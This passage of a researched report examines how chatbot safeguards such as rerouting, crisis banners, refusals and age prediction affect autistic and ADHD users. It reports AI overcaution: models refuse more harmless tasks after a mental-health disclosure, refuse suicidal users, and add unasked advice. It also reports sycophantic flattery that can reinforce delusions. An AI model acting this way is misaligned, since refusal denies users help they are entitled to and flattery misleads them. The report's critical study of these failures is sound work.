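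Reading level is better evidence because it could have risen or fallen. It fell by an average of 0.86 school grades, from 12.7 to 11.8. This suggests that the disclosures made the answers somewhat simpler, though an earlier request in the conversation could have affected the style for reasons unrelated to disability.

For autism and ADHD, the comparison between kinds of disability is the more useful result, because noise should inflate both sides about equally. Cognitive disclosures, which include autism, ADHD and dyslexia, led to almost the same loss of content as sensory and physical ones (a difference of 0.013, which could easily be chance). But they made the tone more patronising, with more analogies and more phrases like "simply put". The difference in tone was 0.029, which is large given that the average shift was 0.062. However, some of the cognitive disclosures asked for structured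 or plain-language help, and a model that responds to such a request with a simpler answer is doing what the user wanted. Upadhyay and colleagues therefore treat even this result as exploratory.

The researchers also tested newer commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but only on prompts that had already produced large effects in the open-weight models. These tests show that the problem can occur in commercial models, but not how often it does.

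### Does safety training cause the problem?

Safety training is one suspected cause of such effects, and Rizvi and colleagues argue for this explanation using their rewriting experiment. They asked models to rewrite text in the voice of an autistic person talking to other autistic people, and in the voice of a neurotypical person talking to other neurotypical people. They did not tell the models that the user was autistic. The experiment therefore tests how models imitate autistic people, which may or may not be related to how they treat autistic users.

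Across 13,274 pairs from seven models, the autistic versions kept slightly less of the wording than the other versions. The difference was too consistent to be chance, but both preserved the meaning equally well.

Rizvi and colleagues regard the loss of wording as a distortion, but whether it is one depends on who wrote the original. The sentences come from AUTALIC, the dataset of posts labelled for ableism, and some are insults aimed at autistic people. A good writer would have to change a neurotypical person's insult more to put it in an autistic person's voice than in a neurotypical one.

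The argument for blaming safety training is that the models' failures seemed to depend on how developers had trained them, not on their size. Mistral NeMo often left the autistic version blank, Dolphin Mistral invented new content, and Gemma 3 and a DeepSeek model described the task instead of doing it.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because the models also differ in their makers, training data and settings. Dolphin Mistral failed even though it is an "uncensored" model, meaning that its developer tried to remove the usual refusals. The claim that the largest model did worst rests on a 20-billion-parameter safety classifier, and a system built to judge text may be bad at rewriting it for reasons unrelated to autism. The prompt also told the models to save their work in an Excel file, which they presumably couldn't do. Rizvi and colleagues acknowledge that,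 for the models that talked about the task, they can't separate the effect of this instruction from the effect of training.

Some developers publish models from several stages of training, so researchers could make the before-and-after comparison that this experiment lacked. Until they do, the theory is plausible but unproven. Upadhyay and colleagues saw a related pattern and declined to attribute it to any stage of training, which seems right on the present evidence.

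### Refusals and crisis messages

No published experiment appears to have sent chatbots messages about a crisis, or requests they might refuse, and varied only whether the user was autistic or had ADHD. None of the experiments above tested replies to possible delusions. This is a serious gap because safeguards matter most in these situations.

The closest evidence comes from *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026), which varied whether the user mentioned a mental health condition. The models were agents that could use tools such as web search to carry out tasks. Yildirim gave them 176 harmful tasks and a harmless counterpart to each. Some prompts began with a short biography of someone who coordinates projects and likes films. Others had the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

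| Share of harmless tasks refused | No biography | Ordinary biography | Biography with mental health condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |

The extra sentence made these models refuse harmless tasks more often, and it made most models refuse harmful tasks more often too. GPT-5.2, for example, refused 59% of harmful tasks with the disclosure and 53% with the ordinary biography. Lowering a classifier's threshold has the same effect, increasing caution everywhere without better separating harmless tasks from harmful ones. Many of the differences were modest, though, and not all were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

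The middle column shows why such a test needs an ordinary biography for comparison. For Haiku and Opus, more than half of the total increase came from that biography, which disclosed nothing sensitive. Comparing "I have a mental health condition" with no biography would have made the whole effect look like a result of the disclosure. The invitation experiment has this weakness, because its comparison prompts left out "I am autistic" without replacing it. But its effects were much bigger, and models responded in opposite directions to different traits, so the weakness probably explains little of those effects.

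The same result may not hold for autism. In a smaller follow-up by Yildirim, disclosures of a physical disability and a chronic health condition did not consistently raise refusals, so the models may respond to mental illness in particular. But many neurodivergent people also have depression or anxiety, and some will mention it.

There is also evidence that who is asking affects how often chatbots recommend professional help. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) put the same mental health cases to 41 models from the point of view of a patient, a caregiver and a clinician. The models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, and in 66% of answers to clinicians. The difference is mostly sensible, because a clinician is already a professional, but it shows that a model's referrals can change a great deal when the facts of the case stay the same.

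The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could collect several hundred harmless but blunt messages, like the one from the woman with the humming light, and send each in three versions. One would include "I'm autistic", another "I have ADHD", and the third something irrelevant, such as "I'm left-handed". If the chatbot replied with crisis messages to 10% of the left-handed versions and 15% of the autistic ones, about 700 different messages would usually be enough to detect the difference. Repeating a few messages many times would be less reliable, because the result might depend on those particular messages.

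The researchers would then need a second set of prompts, written with clinicians and autistic people, in which the user really is in danger. A chatbot might offer help sooner to someone who says they are autistic, or it might attribute their despair to autism, as clinicians sometimes do.

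## Safeguards in deployed chatbots and what their makers measure

The companies that run chatbots could do much of this testing, since they have access to real conversations and test each model before releasing it. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish some results, but these cover how their models respond to people in danger in much more detail than how often a safeguard interrupts someone who is fine.

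### OpenAI's three categories

OpenAI began testing rerouting in September 2025. It had promised to reroute conversations with signs of acute distress, but Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025), which covers far more. Some users complained about the switch. By October the company had also added break reminders and defined three kinds of conversation that it wanted ChatGPT to handle better. For each, it wrote a guide to the warning signs and to good and bad replies, then trained the model to follow it.

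| Category | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | Test score, August 2025 model | Test score, October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

Each score is the share of replies, across more than 1,000 test conversations per category, that complied with the guides. OpenAI deliberately picked difficult conversations, so a score of 92% doesn't mean ChatGPT goes wrong in 8% of ordinary conversations about mental health.

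OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the scoring in more detail, and its results for psychosis and emotional reliance match those in the table. A language model grades each reply, mainly on whether it contains anything that OpenAI's policies disallow, so a reply that offers a helpline to someone who doesn't need one could pass. The test conversations were also chosen because they showed signs of danger, so there is little opportunity to catch false positives.

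The weekly shares also depend on detection, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change them considerably. If 3% of users were autistic and the company wrongly counted one in 200 of them as emotionally reliant each week, the miscounted users would make up 0.015% of all users. That is a tenth of the published figure, and readers could not detect the error from the total.

Clinicians also compared more than 1,800 replies from the new model and older ones. They judged that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis and other severe symptoms, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. But they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time. If they approved of about half the replies, chance would produce 50% agreement, so the midpoint of that range, 74%, is roughly halfway between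 chance and perfect agreement. OpenAI doesn't say what they disagreed about, so readers can't tell whether some clinicians found a reply intrusive that others thought was caring.

### The reply to a user who prefers AI

The sample reply on emotional reliance illustrates the behaviour that the 97% score measures. After the user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people, ChatGPT thanks them and says it is there to add to what other people give them. It tells them that real people "can surprise you, challenge you" and that they deserve connection with others, then asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

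An autistic user who relies on routine may find people tiring precisely because people are surprising. The line about deserving connection assumes the user has too little of it, but they may have just come home from dinner with friends and want a conversation in which nobody watches their face.

The closing question is the best part of the reply because it gives the user a chance to explain. One person might answer that a chatbot lets them pause for ten minutes. Another might say that they haven't seen anyone since March. The second answer would be a good reason to encourage contact with other people, especially given the high suicide rate among autistic people. ChatGPT could tailor its encouragement to the answer if it asked the question first.

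### Safeguards that reach beyond one conversation

In May 2026 OpenAI reported results for its safety summaries, notes that carry signs of serious risk from one conversation to the next. Safe responses in difficult tests involving suicide and self-harm improved by 39% across separate conversations. Better use of context within a single long conversation improved them by 50%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

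The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An accurate summary can still mislead by leaving out context. A note that the woman with the humming light "said she could not do this any more" would be true but leave out the desk. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries, which is reassuring, at least for most users.

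Another new safeguard alerts someone outside the chat. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how an adult user can nominate a friend or relative, who must accept the role. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then look at the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact gets a short message that includes none of the chat.

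OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may not always reflect exactly what the user is experiencing. The reviewers don't know the user and could misread a blunt message, as a classifier could, but the contact may know that this user's "shutdown" means two hours in a dark room. For autistic people who avoid crisis lines because they fear the police, an alert to a friend they chose could be easier to accept, though ChatGPT will still recommend emergency services when they appear to be needed.

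OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives more space to false positives than the 2025 reports did. It compares how safely each model handles harmful requests with how helpful it is on legitimate ones. Astra did better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both, and OpenAI says it is less likely to add excessive or needlessly judgmental caveats. This is the right kind of test, but it covers users as a whole. OpenAI also ran its main safety tests on the model alone, so they don't measure mistakes by a router or a separate classifier.

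### Anthropic's classifier and tests

A classifier scans conversations with Claude as they happen and can trigger a crisis banner. The banner offers a chat with a trained professional, a helpline or local resources. These come from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries. Fiction about suicide can also trigger the banner, so a novelist may see it while working on a chapter, though it is easier to ignore than a refusal.

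Anthropic tested the chatbot itself in several ways, without its usual system prompt.

| Result | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reply to a single message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Refusal of a harmless request | 0% | 0.075% | 0.075% | 0% |
| Appropriate behaviour over a longer conversation | 56% | 86% | 78% | – |
| Recovery after an older model's replies in a real conversation | 36% | 91% | 73% | – |

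A refusal rate of 0.075%, or about one in 1,300, is very low. But it does not count answers that include an unwanted helpline or full answers with a banner above them, so it does not measure how often the classifier is triggered by mistake.

The harmless requests were on topics such as suicide prevention research. Anthropic put messages whose intent was unclear, including indirect expressions of distress, in a third group and gave no score for it. The message about the humming light would probably belong there.

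The test of longer conversations counts excessive caution as a mistake. It checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions, offers resources without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and sharing too much. But it combines these errors into a single score, so the finding that Opus 4.5 fell short in 14% of scenarios doesn't show whether the model was too cautious or not cautious enough.

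A similar tradeoff appears in Anthropic's work on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. When the company asked its models to continue older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, found that this could feel excessive, and reduced the tendency in Opus. Haiku might better protect someone whose unusual theory about aircraft is a sign that they are losing touch with reality, but it might also be more annoying to someone whose favourite subject is aircraft.

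In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 rarely refused harmless requests but had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. Changes to the website's system prompt largely fixed this. Anthropic said its next model that year, Opus 5, had one of the lowest refusal rates for harmless requests of any recent model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. It gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, though the system prompt helped. A company can change a system prompt quickly, but the change protects only people who use Claude through that prompt, because other companies that build apps on the model write their own instructions.

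### Long conversations and advice to sleep

Anthropic has also inserted a reminder into long conversations. Fitzgerald's *The Long Conversation Problem* quotes its text, which users found in Claude's displayed reasoning. The reminder told Claude to skip flattery, evaluate theories critically, and avoid reinforcing beliefs if a user showed signs of mania, psychosis or dissociation. Anthropic's published instructions for Fable 5.1 contain a similar rule about mania and psychosis.

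Fitzgerald complains that a friendly collaborator turned cold and suspicious partway through a conversation, whatever the subject. Many autistic people and people with ADHD like to spend hours on one interest, so they would meet this change more often than others. Some might be glad to lose the flattery, while others might find the unexplained change upsetting. Fitzgerald's evidence is a collection of users' reports, so it can't show how common either reaction is.

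His proposal to make such safeguards invisible seems wrong for many of these users. Wilson and colleagues' autistic participants wanted clear explanations of what would happen next. A short note telling the user that Claude becomes more critical in long conversations would suit that preference better than a hidden instruction.

Anthropic apparently didn't intend Claude to tell people to go to bed. In *Anthropic Explains Why AI Bot Claude Tells Users To Go To Sleep*, Freiberger quotes Sam McCallister of Anthropic, who called the behaviour "a bit of a character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. He said Claude often told him to sleep during the day. Freiberger blames Claude's safety training, but McCallister's quoted remarks don't establish the cause.

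A person with ADHD who has lost track of time at three in the morning may be grateful for a chatbot's suggestion to rest, but in the afternoon the same suggestion could break concentration that took hours to build. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported whether such advice helps people with ADHD or how often they follow it.

### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

The most detailed figures from real use concern Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which runs Ash, so the study is not independent.

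Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot can offer crisis resources itself, and a separate classifier can show a banner. For the audit, another language model screened each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed conversations that this model had flagged but the classifier had not.

The researchers confirmed 80 conversations that the classifier had missed. In 77 of them the chatbot had supplied crisis resources anyway, which supports having two layers. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. The researchers report a failure rate of 0.38%, but this divides the three failures by all 800 conversations that the auditing model flagged, many of which involved no risk. Among the 80 confirmed misses, the failure rate is nearly 4%.

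The classifier and the auditing model both flagged another 456 conversations. Even if all of them involved real risk, the classifier caught at most 85% of the cases the audit identified. Clinicians did not review those 456, so the study doesn't show how many of Ash's banners were unnecessary.

Clinicians who couldn't see the auditing model's results read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found signs of suicide risk or self-harm in six. The model had flagged all six, along with five false positives, so its precision was 55%. With only six real cases, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 54% to 100%.

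Precision would be much lower in a general chatbot, where danger is rarer. At ChatGPT's weekly rate of 0.15%, only about 15% of the auditing model's flags would be right, even if it caught every case and raised false alarms no more often than it did with Ash. Reviewing false alarms also takes time. In September 2025, clinicians checked 276 conversations that the model had flagged in at least one of its four readings, and found no risk in 231 of them. This was too much work, so in December they checked only conversations flagged in at least three readings.

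One conversation shows why a chatbot may detect a risk that a classifier misses. The user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours stood for how close they were to acting. When they later used only the code, the classifier didn't detect the risk, but Ash used the earlier explanation to interpret the message and offered help. An autistic user who has their own words for distress might benefit in the same way, though the study doesn't report results by neurotype.

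### Refusals to suicidal users

In *Risk and Refusal* (October 2026), Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues examined how models respond when a user discloses suicidal thoughts. They gave eight models roughly 3,200 social media posts about suicide or self-harm and used another model to judge the replies. A reply counted as a refusal if it declined to engage or only referred the person elsewhere.

Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, refused 21–28% of the posts, depending on the dataset. Llama 3.1 8B refused 10–19% and GPT-4o mini 3–7%, while the others, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, refused very few. Replies that engaged with a post could still be unsafe. On posts from a forum for suicidal people, 18–64% of replies, depending on the model, had at least one fault, such as ignoring part of what the person had said or giving false information.

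The researchers then tried two changes to the prompt. In one, they labelled the themes of the post, such as loneliness or suicidal intent. The labels tended to reduce refusals, but on the forum posts they made faulty replies more common in four of the eight models and did not significantly reduce them in any. In the other, they gave the models a protocol, developed with clinicians, for acknowledging distress, checking immediate safety and offering support. The protocol significantly reduced faults in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the models that had refused most often refused less. Among Gemini's replies to forum posts, the share containing inaccurate information fell from 10.5% to 0.6%.

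Goel and colleagues also suppressed the internal pattern of activity that makes Phi and Llama refuse harmful requests. The models then almost stopped explicitly refusing suicidal users, which suggests that they had been treating pleas for help somewhat like harmful requests. But faults became more common in five of six comparisons. Removing refusals is therefore not enough, because the model must also be able to produce a good reply.

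In Gupta and Buryi's experiment, a profile of a neurodivergent user hardly changed how often models encouraged masking, but explicit instructions did. Telling a model that a user is autistic may therefore do little good without instructions on how to use that fact. Goel and colleagues warn against needless crisis escalation in their protocol, but they included no set of harmless messages to test for it.

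A chatbot can also disengage without refusing to answer. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, asked 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients and rate 829 replies from one open model, OLMo-2-32b. The client revealed another risk factor with each message, and the model became less likely to invite further conversation. Because risk factors and conversation length increased together, the experiment can't separate their effects. If length is the cause, people who need many messages to explain how they feel could lose support just as they reach the point.

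### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some jurisdictions, including New York and California, require certain chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human. The idea is that people are less likely to become dependent on a chatbot if they remember that it can't feel anything for them. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in a 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

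Their first argument is that the reminders give users information they already have. In several studies, people in relationships with chatbots understood what they were talking to and became attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or tell people at school what they said. Confiding in someone tends to strengthen attachment, so a reminder could have the opposite of its intended effect.

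They also argue that a reminder can hurt, because it may tell an isolated person that their only source of support isn't real. Campos-Castillo adds that some users may want to leave this reality to join the chatbot, a wish that one young person who died by suicide expressed in their final message.

The first argument has better evidence than the second. Studies of attached users show that awareness does not end attachment, but the claim that reminders cause distress or suicidal thoughts is inferred from related findings, and one death can't establish it. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves call for research on when reminders help and when they should be paused.

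There is also a reasonable case for reminders. Some users don't have a settled understanding of the chatbot they use, and a child or someone who is starting to believe that a character is alive may need the reminder. A fixed reminder doesn't depend on a classifier to predict who is vulnerable, so it can't single out autistic people because of how they write.

A reminder that a chatbot isn't human can still affect autistic users differently. A user who chose a chatbot because it isn't human may find the reminder pointless or take it as criticism. One who has few other people to talk to could feel the loneliness that Laestadius describes. Nobody appears to have compared these reactions in an experiment. For now, a plain statement at the start of a conversation seems less risky than an interruption while someone is describing a very distressing experience.

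### Adults mistaken for teenagers

ChatGPT's age prediction can change several safeguards at once. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that when the company isn't confident about a user's age, it applies the under-18 settings. This protects more teenagers but misclassifies more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in teen mode and resented having to give more personal information to get out.

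Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system also mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. Catching more minors with the same model would move more adults into teen mode. In its two public explanations of the system, OpenAI doesn't say how many adults are already there by mistake.

The settings do more than hide violent or sexual content. The Astra system card says that ChatGPT applies stricter rules on emotional reliance to users it classifies as under 18, and encourages those who seem to need support to turn to parents, teachers or other trusted people. Disabled adults already complain that people treat them like children, and a 34-year-old autistic woman misclassified as under 18 could get more warnings about her attachment to a chatbot and advice to talk to a teacher.

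It is unknown whether the system underestimates the age of disabled adults more often than that of other adults. Its signals include topics and hours of use, so an adult who loves cartoons or sleeps irregularly might look younger than they are. This is a guess, and the signals may cancel out in the model.

There is slightly better evidence on the remedy, age verification. OpenAI says that it stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI never receives the images, and Persona, the company that checks them, deletes them within seven days. But *The Faces Age Verification Cannot Read* points out that a person who can't hold a phone steady for a selfie may fail the check that a live person is present. Someone with an intellectual disability may need help to upload a document, and may not want a carer to know what they are using.

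Face-based age checks often include a safety margin. POST, the UK Parliament's research service for science and technology, explains that a site for over-18s commonly sets its "challenge age" at 25. A 21-year-old whom the software judges to be 23 would then need another form of proof, which is harder to provide without a passport or driving licence.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, notes that age checks may exclude or discriminate against marginalised groups through bias or inaccuracy. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, says in *Online Safety Act 2023 and people with learning disabilities* that it considered disability and the accessibility of age checks in its equality assessments. Measurements of how age checks affect disabled people are scarce. A re-analysis by the Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, found that the Australian government's A$6.5 million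 trial of age-checking technology contained no evidence on disabled people.

### Why nobody reports errors by disability

No AI company appears to publish the error rates of its crisis safeguards for autistic users, users with ADHD or disabled users in general. The closest measure in Anthropic's September system card is a standard test of bias in question answering, which includes questions about disability. It measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people, but not which users see a crisis banner.

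Privacy is an obstacle because disability is sensitive information, and many users would not want a chatbot company to keep a record of theirs. Stamatis and colleagues withheld their users' conversations from other researchers because of what the conversations contained, even though the users had agreed to take part in research.

Without records of which users are disabled or neurodivergent, a company doesn't know which users to compare. It could look for people who have mentioned a diagnosis, but they may differ from those who haven't. It could also train a classifier to guess who is autistic, but that would intrude on users' privacy and add a source of error.

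The third problem is that the relevant events are rare, which mainly makes missed cases hard to measure. A company would need data on tens of thousands of autistic users to estimate how often a safeguard misses those in danger. False positives are far easier to measure. A company could pay autistic volunteers for a thousand harmless messages, pay non-autistic volunteers for a thousand on the same topics, and count how many from each group trigger a banner, a switch of model or an unwanted helpline. It would not have to guess anyone's diagnosis or access private conversations.

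## Surveys, user accounts and court cases

Until a company runs such a count, outsiders have to rely on what users choose to tell them. Autistic people and people with ADHD have described their experiences with chatbots in forum posts, interviews and a survey, and a few have gone to court. Some accounts describe a safeguard interrupting a person who was using a chatbot to cope, while others describe a chatbot encouraging a dangerous belief for weeks without any safeguard being triggered.

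### Posts from neurodivergent communities

For *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens* (2024), Carik, Ping and colleagues searched 61 Reddit communities for discussion of AI between November 2022 and January 2024. Most had too few posts to study, so the researchers kept the 27 that deal with autism, ADHD, social anxiety or dyslexia. They read and sorted 1,653 posts, comments and replies, about 400 for each condition.

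| Share of entries that discuss using AI for | Autism | ADHD | Social anxiety | Dyslexia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication with other people | 35% | 7% | 11% | 13% |
| Emotional well-being | 28% | 7% | 34% | under 0.1% |
| Mental health support | 8% | 3% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| Learning | 7% | 12% | 5% | 20% |
| Work and productivity | 8% | 26% | 6% | 14% |

In the autism communities, people mostly wanted help getting the tone of a message right or working out what someone else meant. In the ADHD communities, they wanted long documents summarised and big tasks broken into small ones. These findings are based on shares of posts, so someone who posts ten times counts ten times.

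The second row matters most for safeguards. One autistic user wrote that talking to ChatGPT every day was their only social contact and made them less lonely, which might well trigger a safeguard against emotional reliance. Another user shared the worry behind such safeguards. They found chatbots so much easier than friends that they worried they might give up their friends, and they planned to set limits. Someone with ADHD turned to a chatbot because three therapists had made them feel like a "broken alien", and they considered ChatGPT much better than a bad therapist.

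Few people complained about safeguards. One autistic user, who was using ChatGPT to search for words, kept getting stock replies that it was inappropriate to discuss autism in negative terms. The user accepted that the rule might be wise but found it frustrating. Carik and colleagues treat this as part of a wider bias in favour of neurotypical users, and complaints of such bias appeared in only about 1.3% of the autism entries. This is weak evidence about today's safeguards, because the posts predate rerouting and most of the other measures that users now object to.

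Ma and colleagues searched Reddit, X and Tumblr for posts up to September 2025 that contained "ChatGPT" and a word for autism, and found 6,013. They used GPT-4o mini to discard irrelevant and second-hand accounts, and two of the researchers checked its work on 162 posts. One researcher then sorted the remaining 3,984 posts into themes.

Many of these users valued help with getting started. One, stuck in what they called "task paralysis", gave ChatGPT everything they had to do and asked it to set priorities. Others had it soften blunt emails, which saved effort. But one user began running every email through ChatGPT and eventually felt that an algorithm was dealing with people on their behalf, which they called the "ultimate masking". This harm would be hard for a safeguard to detect, since each message looks like an ordinary request for help with writing.

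Ma and colleagues also report that ChatGPT reinforced delusional thinking, but the posts they quote show little of it. In one, a user warns others not to diagnose themselves with ChatGPT because it is "coded to agree with you". In another, a user boasts of convincing ChatGPT that it was autistic. These are good examples of sycophancy, which could plausibly reinforce a delusion, but neither writer appears to have had one.

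The researchers ended up with 239 labels for benefits and 50 for risks. These counts don't measure how common benefits and risks were, because a label can cover one post or hundreds. Some autistic people had stopped using ChatGPT on principle, because of its environmental effects or its use of other people's work.

### Autistic workers and a job coach

Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) recruited 11 autistic adults for *It's the only thing I can trust* through email lists, including autism advocacy lists, and by contacting people directly. Each participant brought their own problems at work to GPT-4 and to a graduate student pretending to be a chatbot.

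Nine of the 11 participants preferred GPT-4. They rated its helpfulness at 5.75 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.2 for the student. They liked its numbered lists, its quick answers and its politeness, and several had nobody else to ask. The student had only three years of work experience, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 would beat a good professional.

A counsellor and job coach for neurodivergent people read the transcripts afterwards and thought that much of GPT-4's advice matched her own. But she found some of it misleading. The advice to "be approachable" came with no explanation of what that involves, and the advice on difficult meetings tended to be written as if they would go well. Someone who followed the script for requesting an accommodation would have no plan if the manager refused.

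Only two participants told GPT-4 that they were autistic. It then gave somewhat less of this neurotypical advice, but in one example it suggested that the user tell people at work about their autism, which can be risky.

Jang and colleagues ask who should decide what counts as a good answer. The same question applies to safeguards, because OpenAI had clinicians write its ideal replies. A clinician and an autistic user may disagree about whether a reply is good even when both understand it.

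The study also suggests that having a chatbot ask a question before it offers a helpline may not suit every user. The student often asked follow-up questions, while GPT-4 guessed at the context and answered at once. Four participants disliked the guessing, but seven found the extra questions off-putting. One autistic user in Carik and colleagues' sample had rewritten a popular "life coach" prompt because being asked questions made their mind go blank. One specific question with a few possible answers may work better for such users than an open invitation to talk.

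### The GPT-4o survey

Unlike these studies, *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025) covered rerouting, in which ChatGPT passes a sensitive message to a different model. GPT-4o was an older ChatGPT model that many users loved for its warm, agreeable tone. OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025, restored it for paying customers a day later after protests, and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

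Both authors disclose that they belonged to the campaign to keep GPT-4o and used the model as an accessibility aid. They advertised the survey through the campaign's hashtag on X and through a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. After removing people who failed basic checks, they had 645 respondents, 421 of whom still used GPT-4o.

The survey asked those current users whether they had avoided GPT-4o in a difficult moment because of concerns about rerouting. In response, 47.3% said that they had lost necessary support at a critical moment because of rerouting, 32.5% that they had used the service with hesitation, 11.2% that they had found an alternative, and 9% that nothing like this had happened. Some of the 47.3% may therefore have stayed away because they feared rerouting, without having been rerouted during a crisis.

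The survey also compared people who reported a disability, illness or mental health condition with people who didn't.

| Reported effect of rerouting | With a condition | Without a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Current users who lost necessary support at a critical moment | 55.1% of 256 | 35.2% of 165 |
| Former users whose use it disrupted critically, causing them to leave | 64.9% of 94 | 53.3% of 30 |
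| Former users who reported any harm to daily functioning | 91.5% of 94 | 73.3% of 30 |

The second difference is within sampling error. If the two groups were really alike, samples of this size would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time (z is about 1.1). A difference at least as large as the third would occur about 2% of the time, and one as large as the first almost never (z is about 4).

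But self-selection is a bigger problem than chance. Duchesne and Xu advertised an "accessibility impacts survey" to people who were already angry, and disabled people who had lost something were the most likely to answer. Suppose 20% of GPT-4o users had lost support at a critical moment because of rerouting, and the rate was the same for users with and without a condition. If affected users with a condition were five times as likely to respond as unaffected users, and affected users without a condition were slightly more than twice as likely, the survey would find that about 55% of respondents with a condition and 35% of those without had lost support. Those are almost exactly the published figures, so the survey could have produced them without any real difference between the groups.

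Duchesne and Xu overstate some other results. In their summary, they describe the first row of the table as comparing people who benefit more and less from GPT-4o, but it compares people with and without a condition. They also liken GPT-4o's benefit to that of antidepressants. Drug trials assign patients to treatment or placebo at random, whereas these respondents were recalling, during a campaign to save GPT-4o, how well they had been doing before they used it. Of the 78 autistic respondents, 90% called the model a "cognitive bridge" that helped them process information, but the question offered no option for a moderate or small benefit.

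Of the current users, 92% said that ChatGPT had rerouted them when they shared personal experiences or feelings, which fits the broad trigger that OpenAI has described. And 86% felt a need to censor themselves, while 77% had begun to avoid personal or difficult subjects. These figures don't measure how common such guardedness is among ordinary users, but some people say rerouting makes them hide more, which could make real danger harder to detect.

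In a February 2026 follow-up, 110 disabled respondents answered questions about guardrails. Only 3% said the guardrails had led them to reach out to other people. Most would have accepted a compromise, with 94% willing to sign a waiver and 62% willing to see safety pop-ups that didn't interrupt them. Only 18% would have accepted having a case passed to a human.

The complaints also appeared outside the campaign's survey. In November 2025 OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about a new model, and The Decoder reported that the thread drew more than 1,200 comments and that most replies were sharply critical. People described being switched to another model after venting about work or writing a violent scene for a game of Dungeons & Dragons. The first of these complaints resembles the account of the woman with the humming light. Another user accused OpenAI of discriminating against "mentally ill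 & neurodivergent users". The forum attracts enthusiasts who notice changes that most users never see.

### An accessibility aid or a substitute for people

Shiely Amaya, a 29-year-old autistic optometry assistant from Calgary, tends to sob or shake during exams. While she was revising mathematics, ChatGPT invented a fairy called Luma who cheered her on, and she passed with 87%. Amaya knows that Luma isn't real. Her story appears in QOSHE's *Some ChatGPT Users Say Swapping Out Models Is Like ‘Replacing A Service…’* (2025), a repost of a Forbes article. To her, OpenAI's effort to make ChatGPT less warm mirrored the way society dismisses autistic people. More than 6,000 people had signed a petition for OpenAI to keep GPT-4o or release it for others to run. OpenAI replied that a network of more than 250 physicians and mental health experts informs its work.

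Autistics for Autistics (A4A Ontario), a Canadian organisation run by autistic people, takes nearly the opposite view of chatbots. Its board's statement, *Canada’s Autistic Self-advocacy Organization Opposes AI Chatbots (Agents) in Autism Therapy* (2026), describes therapy for children as young as three in which an AI toy plays with the child while the therapist watches on monitors from another room. The board believes this saves clinics money and takes away the human contact that autistic children most need. A4A calls itself the first autistic-led organisation to issue such a statement.

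The two sides disagree less about therapy than they first seem to. A person could reasonably defend Amaya's fairy and oppose the toy, because Amaya is an adult who chose a chatbot and can stop using it, while a three-year-old has made no such choice. But the board also rejects AI friendships and relationships in general, because "people need people", which conflicts with the views of autistic users who said on Reddit that ChatGPT was their friend.

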